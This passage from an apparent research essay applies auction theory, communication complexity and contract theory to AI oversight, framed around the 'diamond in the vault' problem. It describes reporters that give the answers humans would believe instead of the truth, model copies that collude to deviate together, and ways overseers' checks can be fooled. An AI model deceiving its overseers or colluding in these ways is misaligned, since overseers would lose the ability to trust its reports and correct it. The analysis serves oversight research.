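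Nisan and Segal proved these bounds for verification, so they hold for every protocol, including those that ask a sequence of questions. The bounds assume that the bidders are honest and follow instructions. Giving selfish bidders a reason to do so is a separate problem that can require more communication.

Accepting a good allocation instead of the best one does not always reduce the communication needed. With two bidders, selling all the items as a single lot to the higher bidder guarantees at least half the maximum total value. Any protocol that guarantees more than half must exchange at least as many bits as there are ways to choose half of the items. For 40 items that is about 138 billion bits, which Nisan and Segal estimate would take 164 years of continuous typing. They also found probability distributions for which the average communication needed to do better than the single lot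 grows exponentially with the number of items, though they do not claim that these distributions are realistic.

### When a short exchange is enough

The proof requires Ben's dual valuation to be one he could have. In the example, Ana values the table and chairs together at more than the sum of their separate values (10 is more than 3 + 4), while Ben values them together at less than that sum (10 is less than 6 + 7). If everyone knows beforehand that no bidder has preferences like Ana's, this pair of valuations is impossible and the lower bound may no longer apply.

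The first exception arises when all the items are substitutes for every bidder, meaning that raising the price of one item never reduces demand for the others. One price per item is then enough to support an efficient allocation, so *L* prices replace 2ᴸ − 1. Nisan and Segal describe a protocol that finds an efficient allocation to within any chosen error, using a number of bits that grows only polynomially with the numbers of bidders, items and digits of accuracy.

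A slightly weaker condition is not enough. If bidders have diminishing returns, so that each extra item adds less value the more items they already have, an efficient protocol still needs about as many numbers as there are ways to choose half of the items. For thirty items that is 155 million, which is fewer than a billion but still impractical.

Identical items are another exception. A bidder then cares only about how many items they get, so a full report takes *L* numbers. Finding the exact optimum still takes *L* numbers, but O(log *L*) bits are enough for any fixed margin of error. Each bidder rounds their values, say to tenths of the highest possible value, and reports the quantities (at most ten) at which the rounded value goes up. With 1,000 items, each quantity takes about 10 bits, so the report is about 100 bits long. With a million items, it is about 200 bits.

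Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, extends the approach to other goals and suggests calling a problem "hard" if it takes about as much communication as a full report and "easy" if it takes far less. One easy problem is matching workers to firms so that no worker and firm would both prefer each other to their current match. A firm may have preferences over every possible group of workers, so with 20 workers its complete ranking takes about 20 million bits. When firms regard workers as substitutes, a procedure in which one side proposes matches and the other accepts or rejects them can find such a matching for 20 firms and 20 workers in at most about 10,000 bits.

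When the items are identical, directly reporting a rounded type keeps communication low, whereas in the matching problem a step-by-step procedure does so. Segal notes that a full description of a firm's preferences is exponentially long in the number of workers, even if everyone knows that the firm regards them as substitutes. That knowledge does ensure that the step-by-step procedure finishes quickly.

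### An ascending auction against a sealed bid

Indirect protocols can also require more communication than direct ones. Nisan and Segal compare two ways of selling a single item to *N* bidders whose values lie between 1 and 2, when the seller accepts a small error ε. In an ascending auction, the price rises in steps of ε, and at each step every bidder sends one bit to say "in" or "out". There can be up to 1/ε steps, so the worst case takes about *N*/ε bits. In a sealed-bid auction, each bidder rounds their value to a multiple of ε and sends it once, which takes about *N* log₂(1/ε) bits in total.

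With ten bidders and an error of one thousandth, the ascending auction may take 10,000 bits and the sealed bids about 100. Sealed bidding is the direct mechanism with rounded values. It takes fewer bits because ten yes-or-no answers that spell out a number can distinguish 1,024 values, while ten steps of a rising price can rule out only ten.

Asking small questions can take more bits than asking for everything. In Segal's painting example, where two bidders each have four possible values, the ascending auction takes three bits and the full report takes four. With eight possible values each, the auction would take seven bits and the full report six, and the gap would widen as the number of values grew.

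The ascending auction does not reveal how much more the winner would have paid, even when it takes more bits, so the number of bits is not a good measure of how much a bidder reveals.

### From bidders to a model and its overseer

In the vault, an honest reporter that shared the overseers' concepts could answer the question about the diamond with one bit, because the predictor has all the relevant information and the question is public. The hard auctions in Nisan and Segal's theorem involve at least two parties who must combine their private information to find the answer, so the theorem is not strong evidence that the vault's overseers need something close to a full report. No lower bound in this section rules out a one-bit answer, but it is difficult to get a reporter that could give it.

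The bounds become relevant when the overseers know something that the model doesn't. Suppose a model is planning a large building project and knows what side effects its plan will have, while its overseers know which side effects they would refuse to accept. Finding out whether the two lists overlap is the set disjointness problem. If both lists may be long, the number of bits the two sides must exchange is proportional to the number of possible side effects, even if the model is perfectly honest and both sides can randomize their messages. If one list is short, far fewer bits can be enough. For example, a list of twenty side effects out of a billion possible ones takes only 600 bits to send.

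Overseers' preferences may also resemble Ana's valuation of the table and chairs. They might accept a delay or a cost overrun but not both, and with thirty such features there are more than a billion combinations to judge. It would take a separate proof to show that choosing a plan is then as hard as running the auction, because the model contributes facts about the plans and not a valuation of its own. But the auction results give reason to doubt that a few well-chosen questions would always be enough. Other researchers have looked for lower bounds on what a person and an AI system must exchange to reach agreement.

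All the lower bounds for exact answers are worst-case bounds. Overseers of a vault have reason to care about worst cases because a thief may deliberately create one, but the existence of some hard inputs does not show that the inputs they face are hard. Nisan and Segal ask designers to say which kinds of preferences a design works well for, rather than concluding that combinatorial auctions are useless. It would be reasonable to ask anyone proposing an oversight protocol which kinds of questions and states it works well for.

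Verification that takes little communication is hard to transfer to the predictor's reporter. When Ana and Ben verify an allocation, the outsider learns that it is efficient only because each of them would have objected otherwise. A reporter that has learned to give the answers people would believe will accept the claim that the diamond is safe even when it is not, so the proof has no value, however short it is. Overseers would need a check that they can carry out on their own information, or with the help of another party that has reason to object.

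Like the revelation principle, Yao's model assumes a common language. Some bits are also harder to supply than others. Segal notes that a bidder may find it easier to say whether their value is above 1.5 than whether it is odd or even, though each answer is one bit. A short exchange between a network and its overseers could likewise consist of bits that the overseers receive quickly but do not know how to interpret.

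## When a staged exchange beats a full report, and what incentives add

Yao's model assumes that both parties are honest and want the right answer. A seller cannot assume this about a bidder, and an overseer cannot assume it about a model. When agents may not be honest, a mechanism must collect the information it needs and give them a reason to tell the truth. With a single agent, a mechanism can sometimes do both using one short message.

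### Choosing from a menu

Suppose a phone company offers a customer 1,000 plans, each with its own price. Every way of completing the sign-up procedure, however complicated, ends with some plan at some price, so the procedure amounts to a list from which she picks one item. The same is true of any mechanism with one agent. Economists call this the taxation principle and the list a *menu*.

The customer can use 10 bits to name the plan she wants out of 1,000, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A menu of *m* items takes log₂ *m* bits, rounded up. Babaioff, Blumrosen and colleagues (2008) note in *Informational Overhead of Incentive Compatibility* that a rule with *m* possible outcomes needs at least log₂ *m* bits, so no protocol can use fewer if each item is some customer's choice. A direct mechanism would ask for her whole type, which here is 1,000 numbers, the value she puts on each plan. She may have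 to think about all of those values before she picks, but the company does not need to hear them. She also has no reason to lie, because naming the plan she wants is how she gets it.

The overseers of the vault either approve a plan or reject it, so their menu would have two items and the AI could communicate its choice in one bit. But the AI would choose whichever item it prefers. If it prefers approval, it would always choose approval, unless the overseers could attach a penalty that it would accept only when the diamond is safe. They would still have to find that penalty, even though the message is short.

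People can also choose from menus one after another. Suppose 30 people divide 30 tasks by choosing in a fixed order, which economists call serial dictatorship. The first person names one of 30 tasks, the second names one of the remaining 29, and so on. The choices take 119 bits in total. Having everyone report a complete ranking instead would take 108 bits per person, or 3,240 in all. Nobody gains by naming a task other than their favourite of those left.

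*Contextually Private Mechanisms* (Haupt and Hitzig, 2021) shows that an organiser can run a serial dictatorship and learn only the facts that affect the outcome. An auctioneer who questions bidders one at a time can't do this in a second-price auction. When an organiser learns more than the outcome requires, participants may be less honest. The paper cites a lawsuit in which Texas and other American states allege that Google encouraged advertisers to bid their true values and then used those bids to set higher minimum prices for them.

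### When the agent cannot tell which facts matter

The phone customer knows everything she needs to make her choice. A long report is necessary only when the right outcome depends on something the overseer knows and the agent doesn't, because the agent then can't tell which of its own facts matter.

In one example, a road network forms a binary tree with 30 levels of forks, and a sign at each fork points left or right. The agent knows the signs at the odd-numbered levels, and the overseer knows those at the even-numbered levels. They want to find the destination a traveller would reach by obeying every sign.

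The agent's type consists of all its signs. It has one at the first level, four at the third, sixteen at the fifth, and so on:

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁴ = 357,913,941 bits

At the speed of human speech, 39 bits per second, the agent would need 106 days to report them.

Most of those signs are irrelevant, and the agent can leave some of them out. Its first sign points left, say, so nothing on the right-hand side matters. But it doesn't know which way the overseer's sign points at the next fork, so it must cover both directions there. Its report now needs one sign for the first level, two for the third, four for the fifth, and so on:

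1 + 2 + 2² + … + 2¹⁴ = 32,767 bits

That is 14 minutes of speech. If the agent sends only one message, it can't be shorter than this in the worst case, because any two of these trimmed reports differ at some fork that the overseer's signs might lead to.

If they take turns, the agent says "left", the overseer says "right", and so on down the tree. They reach the destination after 30 bits, less than a second of speech, and only 15 come from the agent. Each bit from the overseer tells the agent which half of its remaining signs it can forget. A lawyer questioning a model that has read a million tokens of a client's documents might reduce communication in a similar way, since each answer would determine what she needs to ask next.

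The saving grows quickly with the depth of the tree. Two more levels would quadruple the full report and double the trimmed one, but add only two bits to the exchange. Conitzer and Sandholm showed that a mechanism can cut communication and computation from exponential to linear by replacing a single complete report with several steps. Using several steps does not always save this much, as Nisan and Segal's lower bound for auctions shows.

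### A lie that does no harm

Conitzer and Sandholm also criticised the other half of the revelation principle, the restriction to truthful mechanisms. In *Computational Aspects of Preference Aggregation*, Conitzer (2006) proves that a mechanism in which an agent may gain by lying can do better than the best truthful one.

We can retell his example as a story about a club that must choose a committee of a fixed size, when some pairs of members do not get along. A committee is worth 1 to Ana if it is harmonious, meaning that all its members get along, and 0 if it isn't. She may also have a particular committee in mind, which is worth an extra 3 to her whether or not it is harmonious. Ben enjoys arguments, so a harmonious committee is worth 0 to him and any other committee 2. The club wants the greatest total value and cannot use payments or lotteries.

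The best truthful rule gives Ana the committee she has in mind or, if she has none, a harmonious one. In the second case the total is only 1, while a quarrelsome committee would bring 2. But if the club chose a quarrelsome one, Ana would pretend to have a harmonious committee in mind. So the club has to find a harmonious committee itself, if one exists. This problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

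Now suppose the club picks a quarrelsome committee, which it can easily find, whenever Ana has no preference. Ana can gain by lying only if she finds a harmonious committee. If she does, the outcome is the same as under the truthful rule. If she can't, the total is 2 instead of 1. The club never does worse than before, and it no longer has to solve the hard problem.

Overseers would like to hand hard problems to the more capable party in the same way. However, the club gains only because Ana fails to find the lie, so with a model in Ana's place, the gain would shrink as the model got better at searching. Conitzer's theorem also covers only a specially built family of cases.

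### Paying for honesty

When Ana and Ben each value a painting at 0, 1, 2 or 3, they can find the right owner in three bits if Ana reports her value and Ben then says whether his is at least as high. In *The communication cost of selfishness*, Fadel and Segal (2009) prove that no payments can make Ana honest in an exchange of this kind if she might know Ben's value.

To see why, suppose losers pay nothing. When Ben's value is 0, Ana wins by reporting 1, 2 or 3. The price must be the same for all three reports, or she would pick the cheapest. It can be at most 1, or she would not want to win when her value is 1. Now suppose both value the painting at 2, so Ben should get it. Ana can claim 3, win, and pay at most 1. The seller can't charge her more, because Ben has said only that his value is below 3.

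If Ana and Ben both submit sealed bids, they send four bits, and the seller can charge Ana exactly what Ben bid. The extra bit gives the seller the information needed to set that price. Fadel and Segal call such extra communication the *communication cost of selfishness*.

They use *ex post* incentive compatibility, a standard under which no agent regrets being honest even after learning everyone else's information. Under the weaker Bayesian standard, honesty only has to be best on average, and the three-bit exchange is enough. If Ben's four values are equally likely, the seller can charge Ana 0.75 for reporting 3, 0.25 for reporting 2 and nothing for reporting less, whether or not she wins. She would pay the same amounts on average in a sealed-bid auction, so she gains nothing by lying.

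Fadel and Segal also prove a general upper limit. If honest parties can settle a question in *b* bits, selfish ones need at most 2ᵇ − 1, provided that some payments could make them honest. To stay within this limit, each agent announces, all at once, a complete plan for what it would have said at every point of the original exchange. Payments can then always make honesty the best reply, because the designer sees every plan in full. For the tree of 30 levels, the limit is 1,073,741,823 bits, which is the total number of signs the agent and the overseer hold. So when the parties may lie, the reduction in bits from taking turns could, in principle, disappear, and this seriously qualifies premise 5.

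For auctions of a single item, Babaioff and colleagues show that finding the payments as well as the winner takes at most three times as many bits as finding the winner alone. The bidders run the exchange once to find the highest value and again without the winner, and then the runner-up reports a price. For other rules, if losers pay nothing, finding the payments can multiply the number of bits by roughly the number of participants, so a hundred bidders might need about a hundred times as many.

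When the goal is the greatest total value, incentives can in theory be handled with little extra communication. Each agent states at the end what the chosen outcome is worth to them and receives the sum of the others' values. Lahaie and Parkes (2008) point out in *On the Communication Requirements of Verifying the VCG Outcome* that this can be extremely expensive. If Ana wins a painting worth 80 to her, the seller would have to pay Ben 80 for losing. They study a more practical scheme, in which each bidder pays for the loss that their presence causes the others. Verifying these payments takes no extra communication when there is one unit of each good. With several units, it can take far more, and in some cases no method is substantially better than rerunning the whole auction without each bidder in turn.

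In 2008, Babaioff and colleagues called it an open question whether ex post honesty could ever require exponentially more communication. Theorists have since proved that it can, even with two players. They also found an exponential gap in communication between the ex post standard and the stronger dominant-strategy standard, under which honesty is best whatever the others do.

The second gap exists because people who are questioned in sequence can react to one another's answers. Suppose Ana, whose limit is 80, has to announce her bid before Ben in a second-price auction. Ben has decided to bid 79 if she says 80 and 0 if she says 70, so Ana would save 79 by bidding 70 instead of 80. If she can count on Ben to bid his true value, honesty is still her best choice, because his bid won't depend on hers. With sealed bids he can't react to her, so honesty is her best choice whatever he bids.

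Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák, in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, find the same gap in auctions of identical items with diminishing returns and in auctions of substitutes. Both need little communication under the ex post standard but much more when honesty must be a dominant strategy. Overseers who set one model against another may need the stronger standard, because they can't be sure the second model will follow the protocol.

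### What a question gives away

Payments are one source of extra communication. Questions are another, because the agent can learn something from them about what the questioner wants and fit its lies to that.

Suppose a manager has one job to hand out, equally likely to be any of 1,000 kinds. An expert knows which kinds an outside firm would do better than the manager's own staff, and everyone knows there are exactly 500 such kinds. The expert also has a private leaning for or against the outside firm, which has nothing to do with the job.

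The manager could name the job in 10 bits and get a one-bit answer. But an expert who favours the firm would always recommend it. A bonus for recommending the staff could offset this bias only if the manager knew how strong it was.

The manager does better to keep the job secret and ask the expert to list the 500 kinds of job that suit the firm. The firm gets the work with probability one half whichever 500 the expert lists, so the expert gains nothing from a false list. The list takes about 995 bits, about ninety times as many as naming the job and hearing the answer.

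Fadel and Segal describe an expert and a manager in much the same position. They prove that any exchange that keeps this expert honest is almost as long as disclosing everything the expert knows. Meeting the Bayesian standard can therefore also take exponentially more communication, though here the extra communication comes from hiding information from the agent, not from computing payments. They also give examples with correlated information in which honest parties need only a few bits and selfish ones need an unlimited number.

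With a neural network, this communication burden may be small. The network could write all 1,000 answers to a file, a program could check that exactly 500 favour the firm, and the overseers could read only the answer they need. The 995 bits would pass between machines, and a person would read only one bit. This works only if the overseers know the right total beforehand and nothing else in the network's input reveals which job is the real one.

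Less communication is also needed when the participants know one another's information and only the designer lacks it. *Nash implementation with little communication* (Segal, 2010) proposes a two-stage mechanism for this situation that works for goals such as efficiency and stable matching. However the participants play, they announce at most five alternatives and 4*N* log₂ *N* additional bits, where *N* is the number of participants. For 20 firms and 20 workers, the total is about 1,300 bits. One-stage mechanisms can need exponentially more communication.

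Two copies of a network that have processed the same input might know each other's preferences in full, which firms and workers rarely do. However, Segal's solution concept, Nash equilibrium, only rules out gains from one participant deviating alone, so two copies with the same goals could deviate together.

### When some lies are harder than others

So far we have assumed that the agents can send any message. In practice some lies are hard or impossible to tell, and the revelation principle can then fail.

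Kephart (2017), in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, gives an example. Pam offers Beth a crate of produce that is fresh, decent or rotten, and only Pam knows which. Beth wants to accept the first two kinds and reject the third. A sale is worth 20 to Pam, who can use dyes and scents to change how the crate looks, at these costs:

| | Looks fresh | Looks decent | Looks rotten |
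|---|---|---|---|
| **Crate is fresh** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Crate is decent** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **Crate is rotten** | 30 | 10 | 0 |

If Beth accepts everything that looks fresh or decent, Pam will spend 10 to make a rotten crate look decent and gain 10. Beth should instead accept only crates that look fresh. Pam will then spend 10 to make a decent crate look fresh, but she won't spend 30 on a rotten one for a sale worth 20. Beth gets exactly what she wants, and no rule under which Pam leaves every crate undisguised does as well.

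The usual proof of the revelation principle compares each type's message with every other type's, as if all messages cost the same. Here the signal for a decent crate is to look fresh, and it isn't profitable to make a rotten crate look fresh too. If Beth replaces that signal with an honest one, the disguise a rotten crate needs costs 10 instead of 30.

In 1986, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied the extreme case, in which each lie either carries no penalty or is impossible. Economists call this *partial verification*. They showed that rules under which agents sometimes misreport can achieve outcomes that no truthful rule can. The revelation principle still holds if, whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C, A can also pass for C. Beth's example violates this condition, because a rotten crate can profitably pass for decent and a decent one for fresh, but a rotten one can't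 profitably pass for fresh. Any revelation principle for AI agents with restricted reports must therefore either limit which lies are possible or change what counts as a report.

Kephart describes a version of the second approach. Pam first tells Beth that the crate is decent, and Beth then asks her to make it look fresh. The first step is an honest report, so the principle still holds in a weak sense. But Beth has to work out which signal to request from each type, which is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as the club's search for a harmonious committee.

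Asking for more than one message can also help. *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs* (Deneckere and Severinov, 2000) shows that when each lie is either free or impossible, a designer can achieve the most by asking agents for every message they can send, because an honest agent's full set of evidence is harder to imitate than any one piece of it. If every lie costs something, asking for the same message repeatedly is enough. For example, if a lie would gain someone 50 and each false statement costs 1, asking for the statement 51 times makes lying a net loss. Deneckere and Severinov use this kind of reasoning to explain why employers hold several rounds of interviews.

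Repetition is unlikely to work on a neural network, which can output a false sentence once or 51 times with equal ease. Overseers would do better to ask for evidence that is hard to fake. For instance, a false mathematical statement has no valid proof, so a network can't pass one off as true if it must supply a proof that a computer checks. Working code is weaker evidence, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, but writing a faulty program that passes takes more effort than falsely claiming that a program works.

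### Choosing the winner of a debate

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) applies partial verification to a debate between two opponents who know more than the judge. Each opponent wants only to win, and the facts limit which arguments each can make.

In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage coincided with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know every case, but they want opposite decisions. The minimum wage rose in 40 of 200 historical periods. The politician believes that 32 of these support one side and 8 the other, but doesn't know which side has the 32. The politician has time to check four examples from each economist.

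Both economists can find four valid examples, so the examples alone don't show which economist has more cases. Asking them wouldn't help, because both would say 32. But the politician can state an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven-letter names. The length of a name has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with 32 cases is more likely to have some that fit.

When the economists can't see each other's evidence, the politician can announce a random ranking of all possible submissions and favour whichever economist hands in the higher-ranked one. Each economist then does best to submit their highest-ranked option. If a submission were a single example, the weaker side, with 8 of the 40 examples, would win 20% of the time. With four examples per submission, the stronger side has 35,960 possible sets to choose from and the weaker side has 70, so the weaker side wins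 only about once in 500 debates. The politician still checks just eight examples, while the economists do the extra work of searching through their sets.

The error of this method generally falls in proportion to the ratio between the two sides' numbers of options, and Heckett and Conitzer prove that no method does fundamentally better in every such case. If the economists can see each other's evidence, the politician can do better by highlighting a random selection of submissions, few enough that the weaker side has only a handful of them. A highlighted submission beats one that isn't, and a random table announced beforehand decides between two highlighted ones. The stronger side can see the weaker side's highlighted submissions and very probably has one that beats them all. With this method, the error falls faster than one over any fixed power of the ratio.

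These rules can come close to perfect, but Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, although the error of a given rule is easy to calculate.

The method measures how much checkable evidence each side has, so it is only as reliable as the link between the amount of evidence and the truth. In the minimum wage example, the politician asks which side has more cases, so the amount of evidence determines the answer. If the question were whether the diamond is still in the vault, a thief who had tampered with every camera could supply thousands of genuine recordings of a diamond on its pedestal, and the method would favour the wrong side.

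## Reporting without a shared language

The politician and the economists in the minimum wage debate barely trusted each other, but they agreed on what their words meant. Premise 4 of the argument against full reports is that a model and its overseer lack this agreement, so the model could not state its type even if it were willing. Their vocabulary may have too few words, or its words may divide things up differently from the model's categories.

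### Eight categories and two words

Suppose the network that runs the vault sorts its internal states into eight categories, and its predictions depend only on the category. If all eight are equally likely, it takes three bits to name one. The overseers know only two words, "safe" and "unsafe", and the network may say one of them.

The two words convey the most information when each covers four of the eight categories. Hearing either word then rules out half the possibilities, which provides one of the three bits needed to identify the category. Any other division conveys less. For example, if "unsafe" covers one category and "safe" covers seven, the word conveys only 0.54 bits on average.

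The most useful division sometimes conveys less information than another. If the diamond is missing in just one of the eight categories, the overseers would prefer a word that separates that category from the other seven, even though it conveys only 0.54 bits, because they need to know whether the diamond is missing. An even division would put the theft under the same word as three harmless situations.

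A vocabulary with fewer words than there are states to describe is a *coarse code*, and the network can compensate by using several words per report. A sequence of three "safe" or "unsafe" answers could identify any of the eight categories, as long as the network and the person reading its answers already shared a convention for what each answer referred to.

A longer report does not help if the network's categories don't match the distinction the overseers care about. Suppose the network's fifth category is "an object on the pedestal with the weight and sparkle of the diamond". It covers both the real diamond and a good replica, which the network never learned to separate because no footage it had to predict would show the difference. The category therefore includes both "safe" and "unsafe" cases, and the network's state does not determine which word is right. Even if the network reported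 all three bits, the overseers would not know whether they still had the diamond.

In a coarse code, one word can cover several categories, but each category still has a single right word. When the boundary between two words runs through a category, the right word depends on which side of the boundary a case falls, so the category alone no longer determines it.

If one such object in a hundred is a replica, a reporter could learn to say that the diamond is 99% likely to be safe, but it would have learned that figure from the overseers' records, not from anything the network registered about today's object. The vault's network has no variable for whether the diamond is genuine, so its ignorance differs from that of the AI weather reporter, which has a variable for sunshine and can attach a probability to it.

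### Codes in organisations

Economists have studied coarse codes inside firms. In the model of Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2006), in *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, a salesman meets clients and describes their problems to an engineer. The two can learn only a limited number of words, so each word covers several problems, and the engineer has to work out which one the client has. If word *k* covers *n*ₖ problems and comes up with probability *p*ₖ, and *d*(*n*) is the cost of searching among *n* problems, the best code minimises the expected cost:

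*p*₁*d*(*n*₁) + *p*₂*d*(*n*₂) + … + *p*ₖ*d*(*n*ₖ)

Crémer and colleagues prove that the best code uses precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones. Suppose two of the vault's eight categories each occur 40% of the time and the other six share the remaining 20% equally. If the listener must search every category a word covers, the best two-word code has one word for the two common categories and one for the six rare ones. The listener then searches 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 categories on average, compared with 4 if each word covers four categories.

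Overseers should be wary of such a code. Because tampering is rare, an efficient everyday language would use the same vague word for it as for a blown fuse or a jammed door. In the model, search effort depends on how many problems a word covers, not on how much harm each one does. Overseers who feared tampering most could give it its own word, but with only two words the other would have to cover seven categories, and the average search effort would rise to 6.8.

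Crémer and colleagues assume that an organisation can choose the code its members use. Developers can choose the words in which a reporter answers, but not the network's categories, which emerge from training. In their model, two departments with different codes can still cooperate through a manager who knows both and translates. The reporter in the vault has a similar role, which Astral Codex Ten describes as translating between the AI's ontology and ours. But the manager learned both codes from people who could correct mistakes, whereas nobody can correct the reporter because nobody has learned the network's categories independently.

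Words can also stand for regions of a continuous space, such as colour. *Voronoi Languages* (Jäger, Koch-Metzger and Riedel, 2009) studies a speaker who observes a point in such a space and has only a few words to describe it. Speaker and listener both want the listener's guess to be as close to the point as possible. In the most efficient language, each word has a prototype, and the speaker uses the word whose prototype is nearest. The points covered by a word form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it.

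For points spread evenly between 0 and 1, two words should divide the range at ½, with prototypes at ¼ and ¾. The average squared error is then 1/48, compared with 1/12 when the speaker says nothing. In general, *N* words reduce it to 1/(12*N*²), so doubling the vocabulary halves the typical error. Halving the error along each of ten dimensions, by splitting every region in two along each, takes 1,024 times as many words.

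Jäger and colleagues also show that a population can settle on an inefficient language and stay with it. If the points fill a rectangle longer in one direction and there are two words, one stable language divides the rectangle into left and right and another divides it into top and bottom. Only one is efficient, but if the population uses the other, a few speakers who switched to the efficient one would be worse off.

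Two communities could therefore face the same world with the same goals and still end up with categories that cut across each other. Knowing that a point is "left" in one language would not help a speaker of the other work out whether it is "up" or "down". Conflicting goals make communication harder. Förster and Riedel, in *Distorted Voronoi languages*, find that when the speaker's and listener's goals differ slightly, the regions that words cover shift but the words still carry information. If the conflict is large, there may be no equilibrium in which words carry information.

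People also use the same word to cover different things. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and killed everyone on board. Crémer and colleagues recount that one cause was that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army pilots did not. The Army pilots therefore did not think they were breaking the rules of the no-fly zone, and the Air Force pilots did not expect to find American helicopters there. One question could have cleared up the confusion because both services knew what a helicopter was, but a network may not have a category for everything its overseers ask about.

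### Ontology mismatch

In AI safety, an *ontology* is the set of categories a person or model uses to represent the world. An *ontology mismatch* occurs when the model's categories do not match the overseers' concepts. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with two diagrams of linked variables, one inside the predictor and one in the overseers' heads. They want a *direct translator*, a reporter that computes the values of the overseers' variables from those of the predictor's variables. A *human simulator* is their term for a reporter that gives the answers a human evaluator would believe.

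If the predictor records what is at each position in the room, direct translation is easy. A short program can look up the diamond's position and report which of the overseers' three locations contains it. The overseers' language is much coarser than the predictor's, but each position falls within only one of the overseers' locations.

Christiano and colleagues look for harder cases by playing both sides of a game, in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker tries to find a situation where it fails. In one round, the builder suggests having a computer search for the changes to the overseers' diagram that would let them predict the footage best. With the improved diagram, the overseers could understand plans that used to baffle them and label more examples for training the reporter. The breaker answers that the best diagram may not contain "diamond" or "robber". The overseers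 could then predict the footage very well but could not say what was happening in the room.

People might think in terms of solid objects while an AI thinks in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues find this mismatch useful to picture, but they don't think such a deep difference over physics is very likely. An AI might also predict social trends from principles that never refer to what individual people believe or want. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, in which people wouldn't recognise the AI's categories as abstractions at all.

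A mismatch can also affect which reporter training produces. A developer might favour simple reporters, hoping to get an honest one. A direct translator needs only the rules that connect the overseers' concepts to the predictor's variables, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the translator grows as the two ontologies diverge, while the simulator's size depends only on the human model. To count the people in a room, a translator for a predictor that works with physical fields might have to go from fields to atoms to molecules to solid objects. If the ontologies differ enough, the human simulator is simpler, and a preference for simplicity selects it.

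In such a case, every state of the predictor could determine exactly how many people are in the room, even though the rule connecting the two is too long for anyone to find. The overseers would then have the same problem as if their words were wrong, but here more effort could in principle solve it.

Christiano and colleagues see some reason for hope. They imagine aliens who give people the program that simulates our universe, along with the video it produces. People might have needed tens of thousands of years of science to discover the program's rules. With the program and the video side by side, they might match its variables to familiar objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once found. But nobody has described a procedure for recognising a correct match in every case. Christiano and colleagues were also unsure how much of the remaining difficulty lies in finding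 the match between the two ontologies, and said it might be 50% or 5%.

Friedl and colleagues leave the issue out of their formal treatment. They assume that the developers and the AI share one set of variables, each with a unique name, and that every question asks for the value of one named variable. The fifth category in the vault could not occur in their framework. They acknowledge this limitation and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that corresponds to nothing in one's model of the world. Their theorem that certain kinds of training cannot guarantee honesty therefore applies even when both sides share a perfect language, and ontology mismatch is a further difficulty.

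*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) allows the person and the model to have different ontologies but assumes a linear translation between them, so that each feature the person cares about is a weighted sum of the model's features. Accurate feedback on cases the person understands is then enough to determine the weights, provided those cases are varied. If the model has 1,000 features, for example, 1,000 accurate judgments on sufficiently different cases would be enough. The same weights would then apply to hard cases. In the fifth category, though, no weights could distinguish the real diamond from the replica, because both have exactly the same features in the network.

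### Contracts about things nobody can describe

An argument from contract theory suggests that overseers may not need a shared language. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that two parties who cannot describe in advance what might happen may still be able to write a contract that achieves just as much, as long as they can foresee the possible payoffs and how likely they are. The contract can refer to payoffs, and the parties can fill in the description later, once they know what has happened.

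Suppose a factory orders a part before anyone knows which part it will need. The factory and its supplier foresee that the part will be worth either 100 or 50 to the factory, and they agree on a price of 80 in the first case and 35 in the second. Once the factory knows which part it needs, both can describe the part and both know its value, but a court doesn't know its value. The factory could therefore claim that a part worth 100 is worth only 50.

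The contract can prevent this, without either side having to describe the part in advance, by letting the supplier challenge a claim that the part is worth 50. A challenged factory pays a fine of 60 and may then buy the part for 75. If it buys, it has shown that the part is worth more than 50, and the supplier receives the fine. If it declines, the supplier also pays a fine of 60, and both fines go to a third party. A factory that lies about a part worth 100 gains 25 on the purchase but pays the fine of 60, so it loses 35. Telling the truth would have gained it 20. If the part is worth 50, the factory would refuse to pay 75, so the supplier has no reason to challenge.

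Economists have disagreed about how widely the argument applies, partly because the two parties may prefer to renegotiate rather than carry out a penalty that hurts them both. Still, it is a serious objection to premise 4. The overseers of the vault can't describe every trick that might make the diamond disappear, but they can foresee that a plan will turn out to be either acceptable or unacceptable. Perhaps they could reward the AI according to whether the plan was acceptable, without ever asking about its categories.

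This works when the overseers eventually see the result. If an AI trades on a company's behalf, the company can pay for profits without understanding the patterns that the AI trades on. However, the contract for the part depends on the factory knowing what the part is worth once it arrives. Otherwise, its decision to buy at 75 would prove nothing. The overseers of the vault may never find out whether a plan was acceptable, because the footage looks the same either way. They could use a second network as the informed buyer, but its reward would have to depend on whether the diamond was really there, which the overseers can't observe.

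Payoffs also depend on concepts. The overseers accept a plan if it keeps the diamond safe, so a network that does not distinguish the diamond from a replica can't foresee which of its plans they would accept. Asking about payoffs therefore still requires the distinction that the network lacks.

### A bound for agents of unequal capacity

Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, proposes a lower bound on what it takes to bridge a gap in capacity. Two agents see the same sequence of events but have memories of different sizes. The one with more memory can tell more histories apart, so its categories are finer. Let |*Q*ₐ| be the number of categories that an AI can distinguish and |*Q*ₕ| the number that a human can. The bound on *R*, the number of bits the AI must send at each step for the human to act as the AI intends, is:

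*R* ≥ log₂|*Q*ₐ| − log₂|*Q*ₕ|

For the vault's eight categories and the overseers' two, this is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the same two bits that a one-word report leaves out. The proof is a counting argument like those in Yao's model. If one of the human's categories contains more than 2ᴿ of the AI's categories, at least two of those must produce the same message, so the human will treat them alike even when the AI would act differently.

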